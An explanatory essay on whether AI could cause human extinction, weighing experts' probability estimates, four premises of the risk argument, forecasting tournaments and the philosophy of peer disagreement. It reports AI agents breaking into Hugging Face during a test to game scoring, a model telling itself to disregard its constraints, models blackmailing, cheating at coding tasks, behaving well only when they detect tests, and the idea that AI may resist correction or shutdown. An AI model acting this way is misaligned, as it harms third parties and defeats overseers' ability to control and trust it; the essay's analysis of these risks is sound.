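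Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, supported Coxon and put the chance that AI could kill everyone within the next decade above 10%. Financial Express' *'AI could kill all humans'* reports that this was his personal view, not the company's, and that he called the risk from present models low. He was worried about much more capable systems, and said researchers had no plan to solve alignment for them. A summary at the top of the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) changed the period to "this decade", which ends about six years sooner.

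Christiano warned of a "meaningful risk" of losing control of AI irreversibly in the very near term, but gave no figure for extinction in that warning (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade seemed "not an unreasonable estimate". But he also said, "Nobody knows how to estimate it" (International Business Times, *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*).

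More warnings followed in filmed interviews with current and former employees of AI companies, published by Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangers from AI. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Geoffrey Irving, who has worked for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared humanity's chances to a coin toss. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or more and called that absurdly high. Palisade admits that the interviewees aren't representative. It approached people through its own contacts, most of those who agreed had something to say, and many of them work on safety teams.

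Sceptics replied in the same month. *Will AI really lead to human extinction?* (Kohout, 2026) draws on years of building and researching AI to argue that the warnings make more sense to readers who understand the technology industry's ideologies. That may help explain why the warnings spread, but a belief common in a closed community can still be true. LeCun's objection is about the technology itself. He has compared fears of superintelligent AI to asking in 1930 how to make a jet airliner safe, before anyone had built one, and he expects engineers to make AI safe as they develop it. The comparison is weaker if a single AI failure could kill everyone, because aircraft designers learned a great deal from crashes.

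Both sides have interests that could affect what they say. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told Palisade's interviewers that viewers should be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her. Warnings may help a company by making its products sound powerful, or hurt it if governments respond with strict rules. LeCun worked for Meta for more than a decade before founding his own AI company. Hanania's post about which experts to trust carries an advertisement from an AI company hiring engineers. None of this shows that anyone is insincere, and Coxon gave up his job when he issued his warning.

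The low figures are no better supported than the high ones. In lists of experts' estimates, LeCun's "below 0.01%" often comes with the explanation that he thinks AI is less likely than an asteroid to wipe out humanity. But 0.01% is 15,000 times higher than Toby Ord's upper limit for the chance that an asteroid more than 10 km wide will hit Earth in the next century. LeCun probably meant only that the danger is too small to worry about, and Hinton's 10% may have meant that it is too large to ignore. Hinton's remark that nobody knows how to estimate the chance applies to both figures. Whether either is meaningful as a probability depends on how much of the argument behind it anyone can test.

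## Which parts of the argument for AI extinction risk can be tested?

Most arguments that AI could kill everyone depend on four premises: AI systems will surpass people at strategically important tasks, such as planning, persuasion and weapons research; some of these systems will pursue goals that their makers did not intend; human oversight will fail to correct them; and the outcome will be extinction rather than a lesser harm.

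*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) explains how these premises fit together. People find it hard to specify what they want, like King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and then couldn't eat. An AI system with almost any goal has a reason to stay switched on (instrumental convergence), so it may resist correction. If it can also improve its own design, it may become capable enough to defeat attempts to stop it. Swoboda and colleagues treat deliberate misuse of AI, for example to make a biological weapon, as a separate path to extinction, and the argument for it would need different premises.

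### Surpassing people at strategic tasks

Success at longer and messier tasks would support this premise, especially if people react to what the system does during those tasks. A halt in progress despite more computing power would count against it, as would high test scores that don't carry over into real work.

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, February 2026) was written with guidance from more than 100 experts. It found that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. A year earlier, the limit was under 10 minutes. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, uses a looser standard, the length of task that a system completes in half of its attempts. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) put Anthropic's Claude Mythos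 Preview at 16 hours or more.

METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the test can no longer measure how far ahead the best systems are. Bengio and colleagues also note that performance is uneven. Leading systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad but had trouble counting objects in a picture and recovering from basic errors in long tasks. They think progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow down, continue at its recent rate or accelerate dramatically.

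AI has since produced more striking results in mathematics. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI said that its AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and on 6 October it released hundreds of other manuscripts. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, Klainerman (2026), a mathematician, accepts that many of the claimed results are correct, but argues that proving theorems is a different ability from inventing the concepts that make a theory. Present systems get better at objectives that people set, and he asks what objective could have led from Newton's mechanics to general relativity. He also doubts that AI can keep improving itself without people. As an analogy, he points out that biochemists can make many components of a cell but can't assemble them into a living cell.

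Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026, disagrees. He expects AI to propose new conjectures and insightful definitions within a few years. Whether mathematicians adopt concepts that AI systems introduce will show who is right. Even if Klainerman is right, the premise could be true, because a system might outmanoeuvre a government without inventing a new branch of mathematics.

The choice of test matters as much as the score. When Narayanan and Kapoor wrote their 2024 essay, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 96% chance to "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, defined by results in graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the forecast, but thought that these exams reveal little about whether AI could replace workers, let alone about extinction. A test of strategic ability would have to measure something closer to running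 a company or a military campaign, and no test with published scores does that yet.

### Goals that nobody intended

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR published its investigation as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026). OpenAI had meant to keep its agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 exchanged messages and about 700 joined the attack. In September, according to a CNN report republished by Scripps News, OpenAI disclosed more cases of misaligned behaviour, including an unreleased model that instructed itself to "disregard its normal constraints".

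These incidents show that agents sometimes break the limits their makers set. They are weaker evidence that agents have the kind of goals the extinction argument depends on, which persist from one task to the next and conflict with what people want. METR concluded that the July attack seemed mainly to be an attempt to learn how the test's scoring worked. An agent that breaks rules to get a better score may still be pursuing the goal it was given, though by means that nobody intended.

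Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who run the AI company Mechanize, discussed earlier examples of this kind in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They were replying to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The book's online appendix lists cases such as models that resorted to blackmail or regularly cheated at coding tasks, and presents them as signs of "alien drives". Barnett and colleagues answer that blackmail and cheating are human behaviour, and that chatbots rarely do such things.

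The first answer doesn't help much, because a human drive such as ambition would satisfy the premise as well as an alien one. The second is better, but how much it helps depends on how many tasks agents carry out, since a failure that occurs once in a million tasks will occur about a thousand times in a billion.

Good behaviour in tests is also weaker evidence of safety when a model can tell that it is being tested. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so a model could behave well only during tests. If a safe model always passes a test and a dangerous one passes 10% of the time, a pass multiplies the odds of safety by 10. If the dangerous model recognises the test and passes 80% of the time, a pass multiplies the odds by only 1.25.

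A failure in a current AI system is evidence about a far more capable one only if the cause of the failure persists. Agents that break limits because they misunderstand instructions may stop as they become more capable, but agents that do so because their training rewarded high scores, however they got them, may get better at it. Researchers can separate these explanations by training successively more capable models in the same way and checking whether violations become more or less common. Even a clear trend might not hold for far more capable systems, because researchers can observe it only in systems weak enough to study safely.

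### Failures of oversight

The July attack lasted from the 11th to the 13th, and Hugging Face disclosed it on the 16th. According to *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (OpenAI, August 2026), OpenAI discovered on the 20th that its own agents had probably carried out the attack, and moved to contain them. Oversight therefore worked, but only nine days after the attack began.

Both sides can use this as evidence. Barnett and colleagues argue that engineers make technologies safe by releasing versions, observing what goes wrong and fixing it. They say OpenAI made its models far more obedient this way between GPT-1 and GPT-5, without any single breakthrough. They expect AI systems to go through a long middle stage in which people can't simply switch them off but the systems can't take over either. They say Microsoft is in that position today. The July agents did harm that people noticed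 and survived, as this account predicts.

Yudkowsky and Soares think the middle stage provides too little evidence, because engineers can test their methods only on systems too weak to defeat them. The methods must then work the first time on a system that is strong enough to do so. The two authors compare the problem to enslaving young dragons, which will roast their owners once grown, whether they grow quickly or slowly. Barnett and colleagues object that nobody knows how dragons behave, and they're right that the comparison is not evidence. But the successful fixes they cite were all made to systems that could not have defeated their makers.

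The disagreement depends on whether a fix that works on one generation of systems still works on the next, which researchers can check repeatedly. The premise would be weakened if developers corrected a fault and it never reappeared in more capable successors, even in unfamiliar situations. Successors that learned to hide the fault would support the premise, as would developers knowingly releasing systems that still had it. Even if developers contained 20 incidents out of 20, that would rule out only failure rates above about 14% per incident, at 95% confidence.

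*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, suggests other developments to watch. AI systems need people to mine metals, build power stations and make computer chips, so a system that killed everyone would soon stop working unless machines had taken over the whole supply chain. Each large step towards such a takeover would be a "checkpoint" at which people could see the danger growing and intervene. Governments would pass another checkpoint if they gave AI control over weapons of mass destruction. However, people might notice a checkpoint and still not stop. Companies have commercial reasons to automate mines and factories, and may do so without thinking of it as a step towards extinction.

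### From loss of control to extinction

Three RAND researchers studied whether AI could kill everyone if it tried, and published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* in May 2025. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, describes it in the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* Their starting hypothesis, which one convincing scenario would have refuted, was that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread.

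They concluded that nuclear weapons would probably not be enough to cause human extinction. Even if AI fired all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, the fires would produce less ash than the asteroid that ended the age of the dinosaurs, and the fallout could not reach all usable farmland. This contradicts what CNN describes as the general understanding, that nuclear weapons could kill all human life.

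The team took disease more seriously, judging that someone could probably design a combination of pathogens that killed nearly everyone it infected. Even a pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, however, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually rebuild the population. The main obstacle to extinction would be communities that isolated themselves, which an AI system would have to reach in some other way.

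Ordinary climate change would also leave survivors, since people could move towards the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide, and enough of them could make the whole planet uninhabitable. To cause extinction this way, an AI system would have to organise the production of these gases without international monitors stopping it.

Vermeer argues that an AI system would have to do four things in any of these scenarios: adopt extinction as an objective, gain control of the relevant physical systems, persuade people to help while hiding its actions, and keep working after society collapsed. He thinks extinction would be immensely hard to bring about and could not happen by accident, but that it is "not absurd" to say AI could do it. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) summarises the study as finding that AI is unlikely at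 present to wipe out humanity on its own. The study helps readers judge the premise by describing what would have to happen and how hard it would be, but it does not give a probability.

Eric Xing, who holds doctorates in microbiology and computer science, told CNN that the physical work is a serious obstacle. He compared it to building a Lego model without instructions, where one misplaced piece ruins the whole thing. He said developing drugs would be easy if a good design were enough. He also pointed out that designs for chemical weapons are public but the weapons remain rare, because laws and controls on supplies work.

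Others think such obstacles are weaker than they look. Thomas Larsen, who forecasts AI development, finds it easy to imagine a system tricking a person into doing the laboratory work. Soares thinks a system might use an automated laboratory instead. In another RAND publication, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that safety assessments rely too heavily on the idea that weapons work requires practical skills nobody can learn from text. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Experiments can reduce this uncertainty by measuring whether AI makes an attack easier, but it is much harder to determine whether an attack could leave no survivors.

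Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* makes a different objection, that an AI already in control would face little resistance and could take as long as it liked, so the methods Vermeer's team studied would matter much less. The logic is fair, because the extinction premise assumes that oversight has already failed, and an AI in full control would not need to hide a factory from inspectors.

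But the objection does not explain why such a system would kill everyone. Richards and colleagues expect it to preserve people for as long as it depends on them. Soares thinks people would die as a side effect, because a system pursuing more computers without regard for humanity would rebuild the world in a way people could not survive. Biologists can estimate how hard it is to kill every human, but no existing AI system has had complete control, so researchers cannot observe what one would do with it.

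### The four premises multiplied

Two readers of this evidence might assign the following probabilities. Each figure assumes that all the premises above it are true.

| Premise | Cautious reader | Worried reader | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI surpasses people at strategic tasks | 50% | 90% | 1.8 |
| Some systems pursue unintended goals | 20% | 70% | 3.5 |
| Oversight fails to correct them | 20% | 60% | 3 |
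| The outcome is extinction | 5% | 50% | 10 |
| All four | 0.1% | 19% | 189 |

The worried reader's total is similar to the "10%, 20%, sometimes far higher" mentioned in Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), though those estimates cover different periods and outcomes.

The extinction premise contributes most to the gap between the two readers' totals. Adopting the other reader's figure for that premise alone would raise the cautious reader's total from 0.1% to 1%, or lower the worried reader's from 19% to 1.9%. The capability premise contributes least. Even if new tests convinced both readers that AI was 90% likely to surpass people, the worried reader's total would still be 105 times the cautious reader's. These two readers would therefore learn more from evidence about control and survival than from evidence about how fast AI is improving, which is the subject of much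 of the public argument.

The two readers' estimates differ by a factor of 10.5 on the goals and oversight premises combined, about as much as on the extinction premise. Without the extinction premise, the cautious reader puts the chance of uncorrected AI at 2% and the worried reader at 38%. So someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely can still have good reason to want better oversight.

The figures are conditional, which is easy to forget. The premise about oversight concerns systems that already surpass people at strategic tasks and have goals nobody intended. A reader might give oversight of those systems a 60% chance of failing, but only 20% if they were mistakenly thinking of today's chatbots. Correcting that mistake alone would triple the total.

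Splitting an argument into steps can also bias the result. Ten steps with a probability of 90% each have a combined probability of only 35%, so someone can make almost any outcome look unlikely by dividing the path to it into enough steps. The same method can make catastrophe look likely. For example, someone could argue that humanity will survive only if developers notice the danger, agree about it, find a remedy and persuade every competitor to adopt it. At 80% for each step, the chance of survival is 41% and the chance of catastrophe is 59%. Both calculations also leave out other routes to the same outcome, such as finding a remedy by luck or losing control in a way nobody listed.

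Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, calculated a best estimate of 1.6% for a catastrophe from out-of-control AI, but warned that averages mislead when the probabilities of the steps are uncertain by several orders of magnitude. For example, taking one of the two readers' figures for each premise gives sixteen possible totals. Their average is 3.5%, but eight of the sixteen are below 1.1%.

Tossing a separate coin for each premise also assumes that an error about one premise is unrelated to errors about the others. If one reader is right about everything and the other is wrong, and each is equally likely to be the one who is right, the average is 9.5%. The evidence is the same in both cases, so the increase from 3.5% to 9.5% comes only from the assumption about how the errors are connected.

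### The charge that the claim is unfalsifiable

In his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, the investor Marc Andreessen asked people who fear AI, "What is the testable hypothesis? What would falsify the hypothesis?" He also asked how anyone would know that the danger was getting close, and complained that the usual answer was only that nobody could prove a disaster wouldn't happen. Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, made a similar criticism in 2026, telling CNN that scientific claims must be falsifiable so that they don't become like religious arguments.

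Both apply a version of Popper's criterion. The full claim does poorly by that standard because nobody could observe the outcome, and a forecast without a date can never be proved wrong. But most of the premises lead to predictions that people can check sooner. The argument becomes weaker if capability stops rising, if agents stop breaking limits as they improve, or if fixes keep working on new generations. Richards and colleagues are sceptics, but their checkpoints partly answer Andreessen's question about when the danger is close.

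Barnett and colleagues ask for a theory that predicts how AI systems will behave before superintelligence arrives. They agree that it would be unreasonable to demand proof that a hostile superintelligence exists. They say that Yudkowsky and Soares did not foresee language models, or how easily companies would get them to behave in a friendly way, and afterwards said that their theory had always been compatible with both. When a chatbot is friendly, Yudkowsky and Soares discount this as a result of training. Barnett and colleagues reply that someone who brings home-made biscuits to the office could be planning to poison everyone, but nobody should believe it without specific evidence.

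This criticism applies strongly to anyone who counts an AI's bad behaviour as confirmation and its good behaviour as disguise, but less to someone who says in advance what would change their mind. A prediction also helps settle a dispute only if the two sides disagree about it. The success of AI agents in 2026 is evidence against the view of sceptics who thought capable agents were impossible, but not against that of Barnett and colleagues, who expected powerful AI and think people can control it. The useful predictions in that dispute are about whether AI systems become easier or harder to control as they improve.

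One part of the argument is hard to test. When critics ask how AI would kill everyone, Soares answers that a system able to improve itself would find methods beyond human imagination. No experiment on known methods could provide evidence against that claim. Xing called such appeals "handwaving", acceptable in casual conversation but not as a basis for law. It is reasonable to say that unknown methods are possible, but someone who relies on them has no evidence to estimate how probable they are.

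### Narayanan and Kapoor's case against the numbers

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not act on any of the published estimates of the probability of extinction from AI. They find no sound basis for such estimates in induction, deduction or the forecaster's own judgment.

Induction can work without a perfect comparison. Car insurers estimate risk from accidents among similar drivers. The estimate might vary by about 20% depending on which drivers they choose, but that is accurate enough to set a price. Political events are harder to classify. By 2015 no country had ever left the eurozone, but a forecaster could compare a Greek exit with other withdrawals from treaties or with failed negotiations. Narayanan and Kapoor find no past events even that similar to extinction by AI.

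Deduction can give an exact probability if the theory behind it is good enough. In one story, Sherlock Holmes puts his chance of catching a man that night at exactly two-thirds, because he has worked out that the man is searching for a jewel in one of six plaster busts. The four premises resemble Holmes's explanation, but nobody can derive their probabilities from a theory as he could by counting busts.

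Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's ordinary record cannot reveal whether they exaggerate rare risks, so a good record is not enough reason to trust their estimates of those risks. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. If the two answered different questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100%, showing reliably which was better would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another.

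The result depends on mixing rare events with common ones. If a forecaster gave 1% to 300 independent events that each had a true chance of one in a million, probably none would happen, which would be reasonable evidence of exaggeration. Evaluators could detect the bias by asking enough questions about rare events. They would still have to assume that skill at those questions carried over to AI, and Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to that assumption is harder to answer, because few people would believe a forecast that aliens were about to land just because the forecaster had an excellent record on elections.

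A reader who commented on the essay pointed out that estimates of AI risk also lack a baseline. Astronomers can estimate the chance of an asteroid impact if nobody intervenes, and then work out how much a deflection mission would reduce it. Forecasters can't do this for AI, because companies make their systems more controllable as part of making a good product. Two forecasters who put the risk of extinction at 5% and 20% may agree about the technology but assume different amounts of safety work.

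Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a government should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They conclude that those who want to restrict AI must justify their figures, while those who oppose restrictions do not carry an equal burden. But a government that permits a dangerous technology also exposes people to a risk they could reasonably reject. The conclusion therefore follows only if restricting AI needs more justification than allowing it, which is a political judgment rather than a finding about forecasts.

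Their criticism weakens estimates of the overall probability of extinction much more than it weakens the separate premises. A government doesn't need to know the chance of extinction to conclude from the July attack that companies should monitor their agents more closely. Narayanan and Kapoor support forecasting specific milestones, and they also support policies that would help even if the risk were negligible.

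### Predictions of safety

Confident reassurance about AI has to meet the same standard. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and likely to increase the risk of extinction. Aryeh Englander, another reader, replied that uncertainty applies in both directions. If nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would raise it. Englander also asked whether policies should help even if the risk turns out to be high. Narayanan and Kapoor had promised to defend their claim in a later essay, but it can't rest on the unreliability of forecasts.

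Andreessen's questions also apply to his own position. In *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado* (2023), he argued that AI won't destroy the world. That is also a prediction about systems nobody has built, so he should be able to name an observation that would make him doubt it. A reasonable example would be a large group of AI agents attacking a real company against their developers' wishes.

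Splitting the argument into four premises shows what a very low or very high estimate implies. If someone puts the risk of extinction by this path at 0.01% and thinks AI has an even chance of surpassing people, the other three premises must average about 6% each. After the incidents of 2026, a figure that low is hard to defend for the premise about unintended goals, unless it refers only to lasting ones. Soares calls extinction the most likely outcome, which requires the four premises to average more than 84%. The evidence is weakest for the premise about extinction.

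## What does disagreement among experts show about a threat?

Experts can disagree about a threat because they have different evidence, use different models, start from different probabilities, mean different things by the same words, or have different values. Two engineers who disagree about whether an earth dam is safe could be in any of these positions:

| Source of disagreement | Example | What could settle it |
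|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Only one engineer has seen the seepage records | Sharing the records |
| Models | One expects water to wear the core away slowly, the other expects a sudden slide | A test for which the two models predict different results |
| Starting probabilities | One starts from the failure rate of all dams, the other from that of old earth dams | A lot of new evidence, or a good reason to prefer one of the two rates |
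| Meanings | One calls any leak a failure, the other only a collapse | An agreed definition |
| Values | They agree on the risk, but one would accept it to keep the farms irrigated | Negotiation or a vote |

A dispute can have several of these sources at once. Researchers have asked experts who disagree about AI to argue with one another for weeks or months, to find out which sources matter most.

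### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. It ended a month before the release of ChatGPT, so its forecasts are history and many participants may think differently today. The institute recruited 89 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, disease and other dangers, along with 80 superforecasters, and offered them money for accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, give the median forecasts for AI:

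| Outcome by 2100, caused by AI | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people | 12% | 2.13% |
| Extinction | 3% | 0.38% |

Debate barely reduced the disagreement among participants. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, few changed their minds, even among the most active. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) suggests that people look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more when no result will soon prove them wrong. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. They also overestimated how worried the others were.

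The format may have been partly to blame. In comments on the institute's announcement, some participants said their teams were mostly anonymous strangers who argued in written threads and could wait more than a week for feedback. Other readers doubted that the experts were typical of their fields. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the experts who started the tournament dropped out.

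Different expectations about when powerful AI will arrive explain only part of the gap. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to suppose that cheap AI able to replace all human labour had arrived by 2070. Among those who replied, the superforecasters' median estimate for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, while the experts' rose from 2% to 6%, still six times as high.

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* notes. Both groups had underestimated AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities they had assigned to what actually happened:

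| What AI achieved | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| The score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| The score reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| The score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Each of the four results is evidence, by a factor of between 2.2 and 3.7, that the experts had a better picture of AI progress. The factors shouldn't be multiplied together, because the same general advance in AI produced all the results.

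On the full set of questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both overestimated progress in climate technology, the experts by more. Experts predicted that machines would remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 and superforecasters predicted 0.32 million, but the real figure was 0.01 million. Participants with better short-term records were no more or less worried about long-term risks than the rest. So far, the experts have better predicted how fast AI improves, but these results provide little evidence about whether AI would kill everyone.

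### The adversarial collaboration of 2023

In April and May 2023 the institute ran a smaller follow-up that took more of each participant's time. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to identify evidence that would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. They also recruited a concerned group of 11 people whom they expected to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, suggested many of the people in the concerned group.

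The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million, or the world economy tiny, for at least a million years. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project over eight weeks, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants read background material, debated online and held video calls in which they had to summarise each other's views.

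| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Median at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Range at the end | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |

Even after eight weeks, the most worried sceptic gave a lower forecast than the least worried member of the concerned group. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4, not because of anything the sceptics had said. Both groups could summarise the other side's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap.

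The participants and organisers proposed about 250 possible cruxes, most of which would be settled by 2030. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Sceptics said that such a demonstration would persuade them more than theoretical arguments, while concerned participants would be reassured if years passed without one. Yet Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by roughly 5%.

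Simple arithmetic shows why better cruxes are hard to find. Suppose a worried person puts the risk at 25% and a sceptic puts it at 1%, and both think there is a 20% chance that a test will reveal a dangerous ability. If it does, the worried person will move to 45% and the sceptic to 3%. If it doesn't, they will move to 20% and 0.5%. The gap between them is 24 points now, and would be 42 after a bad result or 19.5 after a good one. Weighted by their chances, the two possible gaps average 24, the same as the present gap, because a consistent person's present estimate must equal the weighted average of the estimates they expect to hold later. A test can be expected to narrow the gap only if the two people disagree about how it will turn out.

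The groups were much closer on other questions. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at thinking in more than 95% of economically important fields, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. Over the next 1,000 years, the sceptics put the chance of a very bad outcome from AI at 30% and the concerned group at 40%. Such outcomes also included the loss of half the population and a severe fall in well-being, so the similar answers aren't about extinction alone. The groups mainly disagreed about timing. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450.

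### What the two sides disagree about

Rosenberg and colleagues traced part of the gap to different starting points. The sceptics reasoned that the world usually changes slowly, so they thought a sudden end to humanity was improbable. The concerned group started from the history of other species, many of which died out after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived. This group was also more willing to trust arguments with several logical steps.

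Readers debated that last difference in comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary. One suggested that people who predict a break with the past have to rely on theory, while those who expect continuity can point to the record. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that this one's failure to persuade people chosen for their forecasting skill is a strong sign that it isn't good enough. The reply has some force, but the superforecasters showed their skill on questions where the past is a good guide, and they also underestimated AI progress.

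For *Why They Disagree* (2026, first released in December 2025), Koçak, Puranam and Truong used several language models to extract arguments about AI from interviews on the *Lex Fridman Podcast*. The models broke each argument into premises and sorted these into current facts, forecasts, claims about causes, definitions and values. They then compared optimistic and pessimistic arguments in pairs and looked for root disagreements, the ones that would remain if the two speakers settled everything else.

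| Type of premise | Share of root disagreements about existential risk | Share expected from how often speakers used such premises |
|---|---|---|
| Causes | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecasts | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Current facts | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Values | 11.1% | 16.6% |

Definitions account for the remaining 4% or so. One pair, Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, both regard extinction as unacceptable and broadly agree about what AI can do now. They disagree about whether its abilities will grow slowly enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether people could recover from a serious failure.

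Podcast guests are not a random sample of experts, and they may leave their values unstated. The language models' attempts to fill in unstated premises help, but some of those premises could be wrong. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196. That supports the extraction but not necessarily the later classification of disagreements. The method found more disagreement over values when the subject was AI companionship, so it can detect such disputes.

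Both studies suggest that AI experts disagree mainly because they use different models of how AI will develop and start from different probabilities. Koçak and colleagues have no category for starting probabilities, so some of what they count as disagreements about forecasts may come from different starting probabilities. Differences in evidence seem less important, since the two groups in 2023 had access to the same material and each other's arguments.

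### Peer disagreement

Philosophers ask how people should respond when an epistemic peer disagrees with them, meaning someone equally well informed and equally good at reasoning about the question. In *Epistemology of Disagreement* (2007), David Christensen gives the example of two friends splitting a restaurant bill equally. They have equally good records at mental arithmetic, but one calculates that each share is $43 and the other gets $45. Christensen thinks each should become much less confident in their own answer, and about as ready to accept their friend's answer as their own.

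Suppose two friends answer the same question, each is right 90% of the time, and they make mistakes independently. The chance that only the first is right is 0.9 × 0.1, or 9%, and it is the same for the second. Both are wrong 1% of the time, nearly always with different answers. When they learn that they disagree, each should therefore put their own chance of being right at about 9/19, or 47%.

Adam Elga defended a general version of this, often called the equal weight view, in *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007). He argued that people who discover a disagreement should trust themselves only as much as they would have if they had been told about it before working on the question. Otherwise they could treat each dispute as new evidence that they reason better than their peers, which would be absurd.

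Thomas Kelly argues that giving peers' opinions equal weight ignores how well each person reasoned. Suppose the evidence about a dam supports a 20% chance of collapse. One engineer reads it correctly and says 20%, while an equally qualified colleague misreads it and says 80%. If they give each other's opinions equal weight, both move to 50%, although the evidence doesn't support that figure. On Kelly's 2005 view, the first engineer could reasonably stay close to 20%. In *Peer Disagreement and Higher-Order Evidence* (2010), he accepted that a peer's opinion is also evidence, but held that people must weigh it together with the original evidence.

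A defender of the equal weight view can answer that the engineer who made the mistake feels just as sure as the one who didn't. Both therefore have good reason to check their work, but their equal confidence doesn't make the evidence fit 50% any better. Kelly's view describes what the evidence supports, while Elga's is more useful to someone who can't tell which of two people has misread it.

Elga points out that people on opposite sides of a moral or political dispute usually disagree about many related questions too, so each has reasons to doubt that the other is a peer. The participants in 2023 were in a similar position, because they disagreed about how much to trust theory, how fast societies change and which historical cases were relevant. Even on Elga's view, their refusal to compromise wasn't necessarily irrational.

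### Why averaging can fail

Taking a middle estimate also requires choosing a kind of average, and the disagreement itself doesn't show which to use. The ordinary average of the two final medians, 0.12% and 20%, is about 10%. The geometric mean, which treats a tenfold difference the same at any scale, is about 1.5%.

Averaging experts' estimates can also discard evidence. Suppose two engineers both think there is a 50% chance that a dam is leaking. Each then sees the result of a different, independent test, which raises their estimate to 90%. The average of their estimates is 90%, but the two results together make the odds of a leak 81 to 1, a probability of almost 99%.

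When experts use different models, the average of their estimates doesn't show how to revise it in light of new evidence. Suppose one engineer thinks a dam's core is cracked and puts the chance of collapse at 20%, while another thinks it is sound and puts the chance at 0.1%. Someone who finds both equally credible can reasonably use 10% for today's decisions. Now suppose a cracked core would produce heavy seepage in 90% of wet winters and a sound core in 10%. If a wet winter passes without heavy seepage, the chance that the core is cracked falls from 50% to 10%, and the risk of collapse falls to about 2%. To make this revision, a town needs a record of both models and how much it trusts each, not just the 10% average.

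### Four faulty inferences

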